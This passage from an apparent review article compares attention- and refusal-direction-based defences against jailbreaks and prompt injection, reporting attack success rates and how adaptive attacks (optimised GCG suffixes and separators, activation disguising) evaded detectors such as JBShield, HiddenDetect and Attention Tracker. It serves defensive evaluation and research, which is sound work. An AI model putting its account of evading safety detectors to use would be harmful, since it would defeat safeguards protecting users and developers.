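The defence reduced attack success on about 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, to 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Replies to harmless prompts changed somewhat in wording because the defence weakens the top 1% of contributions in every prompt.

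Weakening a random 1% of the contributions would be too easy a control, because most of them carry very little attention. A fairer control would remove the same amount of attention from a different path. If that stopped far fewer attacks, we could be more confident that the choice of path matters, not just the amount of attention removed.

The results also cover only GCG suffixes. Hand-written jailbreaks had much lower dominance scores in the same study, so they may contain less hijacking to suppress. The suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so the figures don't show how well the defence would hold against a search run with the suppression switched on. The diagnosis has helped attackers as well as defenders, since Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the hijacking finding to make GCG's suffixes work on more requests.

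### Diagnosed heads and learned heads

If a diagnosis identifies the right attention heads, changing those heads should work better than changing heads chosen some other way. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, made this comparison while developing a defence that needs no diagnosis. Their method multiplies the output $o$ of each selected head by a positive number $\alpha$:

$$\hat o = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

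Here $\tilde q$ is the head's normalised query, the vector it uses to select which tokens to attend to, and $d$ is the query's dimension. Each head has its own learned $w$ and $b$, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ controls how strong the changes can be. An $\alpha$ above 1 increases the head's contribution and an $\alpha$ below 1 reduces it, without changing its direction. AttentionSwitch learns these scaling rules while choosing which 20% of the heads to scale, and it does not change the model's own weights.

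The researchers trained it on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They then tested it on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, six of which were absent from training. For comparison, they applied the same scaling method to every head and, separately, to heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure. ASGuard is an earlier defence that looks for heads vulnerable to jailbreaks and then learns how to scale them.

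| Heads scaled | Harmful prompts rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| All | 92.3% |
| 20%, chosen by ASGuard's diagnosis | 94.7% |
| 20%, chosen during training | 96.6% |

Most of the improvement came from learning how to scale the heads. Scaling all of them raised the rejection rate by 21 percentage points, ASGuard's selection of heads added 2.5 more, and choosing the heads during training added another 1.9. The diagnosis still had some value, since another variant that chose its heads before learning the scaling reached only 92.7%.

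It still isn't clear that ASGuard found the right heads. Scaling fewer heads means learning fewer numbers, which is an advantage with only 30 training examples, and the rejection rate peaked when AttentionSwitch scaled about 20% to 30% of the heads. Scaling a random 20% of the heads might therefore also have worked better than scaling all of them. Obidov and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this random control, which would measure the value of the diagnosis more directly than any result in the table.

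AttentionSwitch had little effect on ordinary use. The models answered 97.7% of harmless prompts with it, compared with 99.1% without a defence. After fine-tuning all the weights on the same 30 examples, the models rejected almost as many harmful prompts (96.1%) as they did with AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.6% of harmless ones.

When the researchers ran GCG and PAIR against the defended models, AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of the attacks on average, compared with 65.7% for the original ASGuard and 59.2% for undefended models. ASGuard also uses a different scaling method, so its result doesn't test its diagnosis in isolation. AttentionSwitch's rejection rates ranged from 98.3% for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B to 71.5% for GCG on DeepSeek-7B, so an attacker with access to the defended model still has a reasonable chance of success on some models.

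### A detector built on robust features

Yin and colleagues drew a different lesson from their analysis of attention heads. Attacks suppress some heads that support refusal but leave others active, so a detector could read the signal that survives. Theirs projects the output of each component onto the refusal direction and keeps the components whose values differ clearly between harmful and benign prompts. It then standardises the values, using each component's mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ on benign prompts, and averages the $m$ highest:

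$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top } m} \frac{s_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The detector flags a prompt if $Z$ exceeds a threshold. This takes one model run and no gradients.

Across ten datasets, the detector's weighted average F1 was 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. On the other six models tested, the detector scored between 0.752 and 0.860, below WildGuard.

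Even there, the lead doesn't come from detecting attacks. It comes from ToxicChat, a large collection of real user conversations, on which the detector scored 0.804 and WildGuard 0.707. Without that dataset, the averages would be about 0.91 for the detector and 0.92 for WildGuard. WildGuard also did better on all three datasets of adversarial prompts:

| Dataset | Detector on Llama-3-8B | WildGuard |
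|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| SALAD-Bench | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| HarmBench, adversarial prompts | 0.891 | 0.922 |

The diagnosis had identified 21 compromised heads and 17 robust ones in this model, but the detector doesn't use that classification. It averages the highest 875 of 1,055 candidate components, so even if all 38 diagnosed heads were included, they would make up only about 4% of the average. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the robust heads as an explanation of why the signal survives. But with so many components in the average, we can't conclude much about the diagnosed heads from the detector's success.

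The diagnosis did predict that *some* signal of harm would remain during an attack, and the detector supports that. On SALAD-Bench, Yin and colleagues scored 0.270 when they used Gemma-2B's own refusals as a detector and 0.976 when they read the same model's activations. A defender could also have found this signal by training an ordinary probe, though, so the natural comparison for the detector is a linear probe on the same activations.

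The detector outscored two other training-free methods on Qwen-7B. It scored 0.856, while Gradient Cuff, which uses gradients of a refusal measure, scored 0.741 and a method based on activation steering scored 0.611. Calling the detector "training-free" is slightly generous, because it uses labelled prompts to choose the components, the value of $m$ and the threshold. On a test of harmless requests designed to look alarming, it flagged 58%, which is fewer than the 67% that Llama-3-8B refused by itself but still far too many for most uses.

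After the detector scores a prompt, Yin and colleagues can use attribution to split the score into a contribution from each token. In a role-play example, words that named the harmful request raised the score on all three models they examined, while words that set the scene had mixed effects. This breakdown could help someone review a flagged prompt, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

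### A perfect AUROC and a 69% miss rate

When Attention Tracker appeared in 2024, it could reasonably be called a guided defence because the distraction effect suggested which attention heads to monitor, and monitoring those heads detected injections better than monitoring all of them. In 2025, Jia and colleagues tested the released detector using Qwen2-1.5B and the default threshold.

The detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on two benchmarks. It made no errors on the first, Open-Prompt-Injection. On the second, which the researchers built from multiple-choice exam questions, it raised no false alarms but missed 69% of the attacks.

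Since AUROC depends only on ranking, the 69% miss rate shows that the chosen threshold did not carry over to new data, and it is only weak evidence against the distraction effect itself. The failure still matters in practice, because an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the attacks.

The adaptive attack is a more serious problem. Jia and colleagues optimised the injected text to produce the attacker's answer and avoid detection. When they optimised only the separator, the detector missed 66% of attacks on Open-Prompt-Injection and 100% on the exam questions. When they also optimised the injected instruction, it missed 96% and 100%. Every attack that escaped detection in the separator-only test also made the model give the attacker's answer.

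The result on Open-Prompt-Injection is more informative, because the detector had caught every ordinary attack there but was already missing most of them on the exam questions. The samples were small (50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other), but a rise from 0% to 66% is much too large to be chance.

Defences that don't use diagnosis had similar trouble. PromptGuard, a text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.92 on Open-Prompt-Injection but flagged 89% of clean inputs. SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore injected instructions, limited an ordinary GCG attack to a success score of 0.24 out of 1 on the same benchmark, but an adaptive version scored 0.46. Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a deployed OpenAI model whose training includes a defence called Instruction Hierarchy. A standard hand-written injection scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. Defences in this field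 are often not robust, and tests without adaptive attacks generally overstate how well they work.

### Monitoring refusal and harm under attack

Developers can test a defence against adaptive attacks and still overestimate it. JBShield detects jailbreaks by comparing a prompt's activations with two directions, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. Its developers reported that modified GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 0% of the time. The stronger attacks that Derya and Sunar (2026) designed for the same model in *Revisiting JBShield* succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings.

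In its best setting, the attack succeeded on 53.4% of the 88 requests (out of 100) for which the search produced a suffix, or about 47 of all 100 requests. A second version of JBShield, which changes the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt, held the success rate to at most 30.7%.

An attack that targeted refusal but ignored the detector succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. JBShield therefore protected against an attacker who understood how jailbreaks work but didn't know which defence was running. The gap between 6.1% and 53.4% gives a rough idea of how much an evaluation can miss if its attacks don't target the defence.

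Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that relies on a different part of the diagnosis. Arditi and colleagues had found that an adversarial suffix weakens the refusal direction. The new detector measures a prompt's cosine similarity with that direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. It compares the list with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts using the Mahalanobis distance:

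$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ records how the 15 numbers vary together. If two of the numbers normally rise and fall together, a prompt with one high and one low gets a large distance even if neither value is unusual by itself.

The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the attacks that had defeated JBShield. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against those attacks and needed no example jailbreaks for setup. Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

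This is the most promising result here for a defence based on the refusal direction, because the diagnosis correctly indicated what to measure and the detector withstood a serious attempt to defeat it. But the result comes from one team's attempt on one model. JBShield's developers had also attacked their own defence, and their figure of 0% did not hold when someone else attacked it.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's activations match a refusal vector in selected layers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, HiddenDetect's detection rate fell to nearly zero against an adaptive attack. The attack both escaped detection and produced a harmful reply 78% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B.

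One detector records how a prompt's nearest benign neighbours rank at each layer and looks for unusual sequences of ranks across layers. It still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B, it detected 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

The explanation behind this detector is less well supported than its results. Zhang and colleagues describe jailbreaks as starting near harmful prompts in the early layers and moving towards benign ones in later layers. *JailbreakScope* found almost the reverse for some attacks on Llama-2-7B, where probes classified PAIR and AutoDAN prompts as safe in early layers and harmful in late ones. The early-layer probe readings were unreliable, so they don't refute the newer account. But a detector that looks for any unusual sequence could work under either account,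 so we can't tell from its success which is right.

### The defences compared

The table applies the four requirements to these defences. A dash means that the evidence above doesn't settle the question.

| Defence | Diagnosis predicted it | Beat a random or untargeted change | Beat a plain probe or classifier | Survived adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Highlighter | Yes | Clearly on Vicuna, barely on Llama-2 | – | – |
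| Attention Sharpening | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Hijacking Suppression | Yes | – | – | – |
| ASGuard | Yes | Its heads beat scaling all heads | – | Barely |
| AttentionSwitch | No | Beat scaling all heads | – | Mostly |
| Robust-feature detector | Partly | – | On one model of seven | – |
| Attention Tracker | Yes | Its heads beat all heads | Not on agent tasks | No |
| JBShield | – | – | – | No |
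| Derya and Sunar's detector | Yes | – | – | Mostly, in its developers' test |

No defence meets all four requirements. AttentionSwitch did well against adaptive attacks without using a diagnosis, which weakens the case that defenders need one. The column for comparison with a plain probe has the fewest entries, although this should be one of the easiest experiments to run. A researcher who already has the activations can train a linear probe on them in minutes, using the same prompts used to calibrate the defence.

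### Why an accurate diagnosis can make a weak detector

The results on known attacks describe prompts that earlier searches happened to find. An attacker needs only one prompt that works and isn't flagged. Let $W$ be the set of all prompts that would make the model comply, and let $s(x)$ be the detector's suspicion score for prompt $x$. A detector that flags scores above $\tau$ stops every attack only if

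$$\min_{x \in W} s(x) > \tau$$

AUROC averages over a sample from $W$, so it can be high even if the detector does badly on some prompts in $W$. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the prompts that work. An attacker who tries 100 such prompts at random has a $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, chance that at least one gets through. Optimisation is usually much more efficient than trying prompts at random.

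Causal experiments don't remove this problem. Attention knockout showed that GCG's suffixes depend on the path to the chat template tokens, but the search that produced those suffixes didn't penalise using that path. Once a detector monitors the path, attackers have a reason to search for prompts that work some other way. The evidence on different heads and backup features suggests that other ways often exist. A defender needs to know whether *every* successful attack must produce the signal, and a study of existing attacks can't establish that.

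Attackers may also be able to evade a detector based on the refusal direction, even though an attack has to weaken refusal in order to work. Harmless prompts have a weak refusal signal too, so the detector can't flag a prompt just because the signal is low. It has to find some other difference between a jailbreak and a harmless request, and the attack may work without that difference. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers disguised harmful activations as benign ones and defeated several leading detectors. They suggest that their own detector is harder to fool because weakening refusal tends to leave an inconsistent pattern across layers, which makes the attack easier to detect. Their 7% result is consistent with this, but only more attempts by other people can show how much harder the detector is to fool.

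Defences that change the model, such as Hijacking Suppression and AttentionSwitch, alter which prompts work instead of filtering them, so they need a slightly different test. Replaying old attacks on the altered model shows how many of those prompts stop working, but the change may also make other prompts effective. Testers therefore have to restart the attacker's search on the defended model, as they did for AttentionSwitch and Attention Sharpening.
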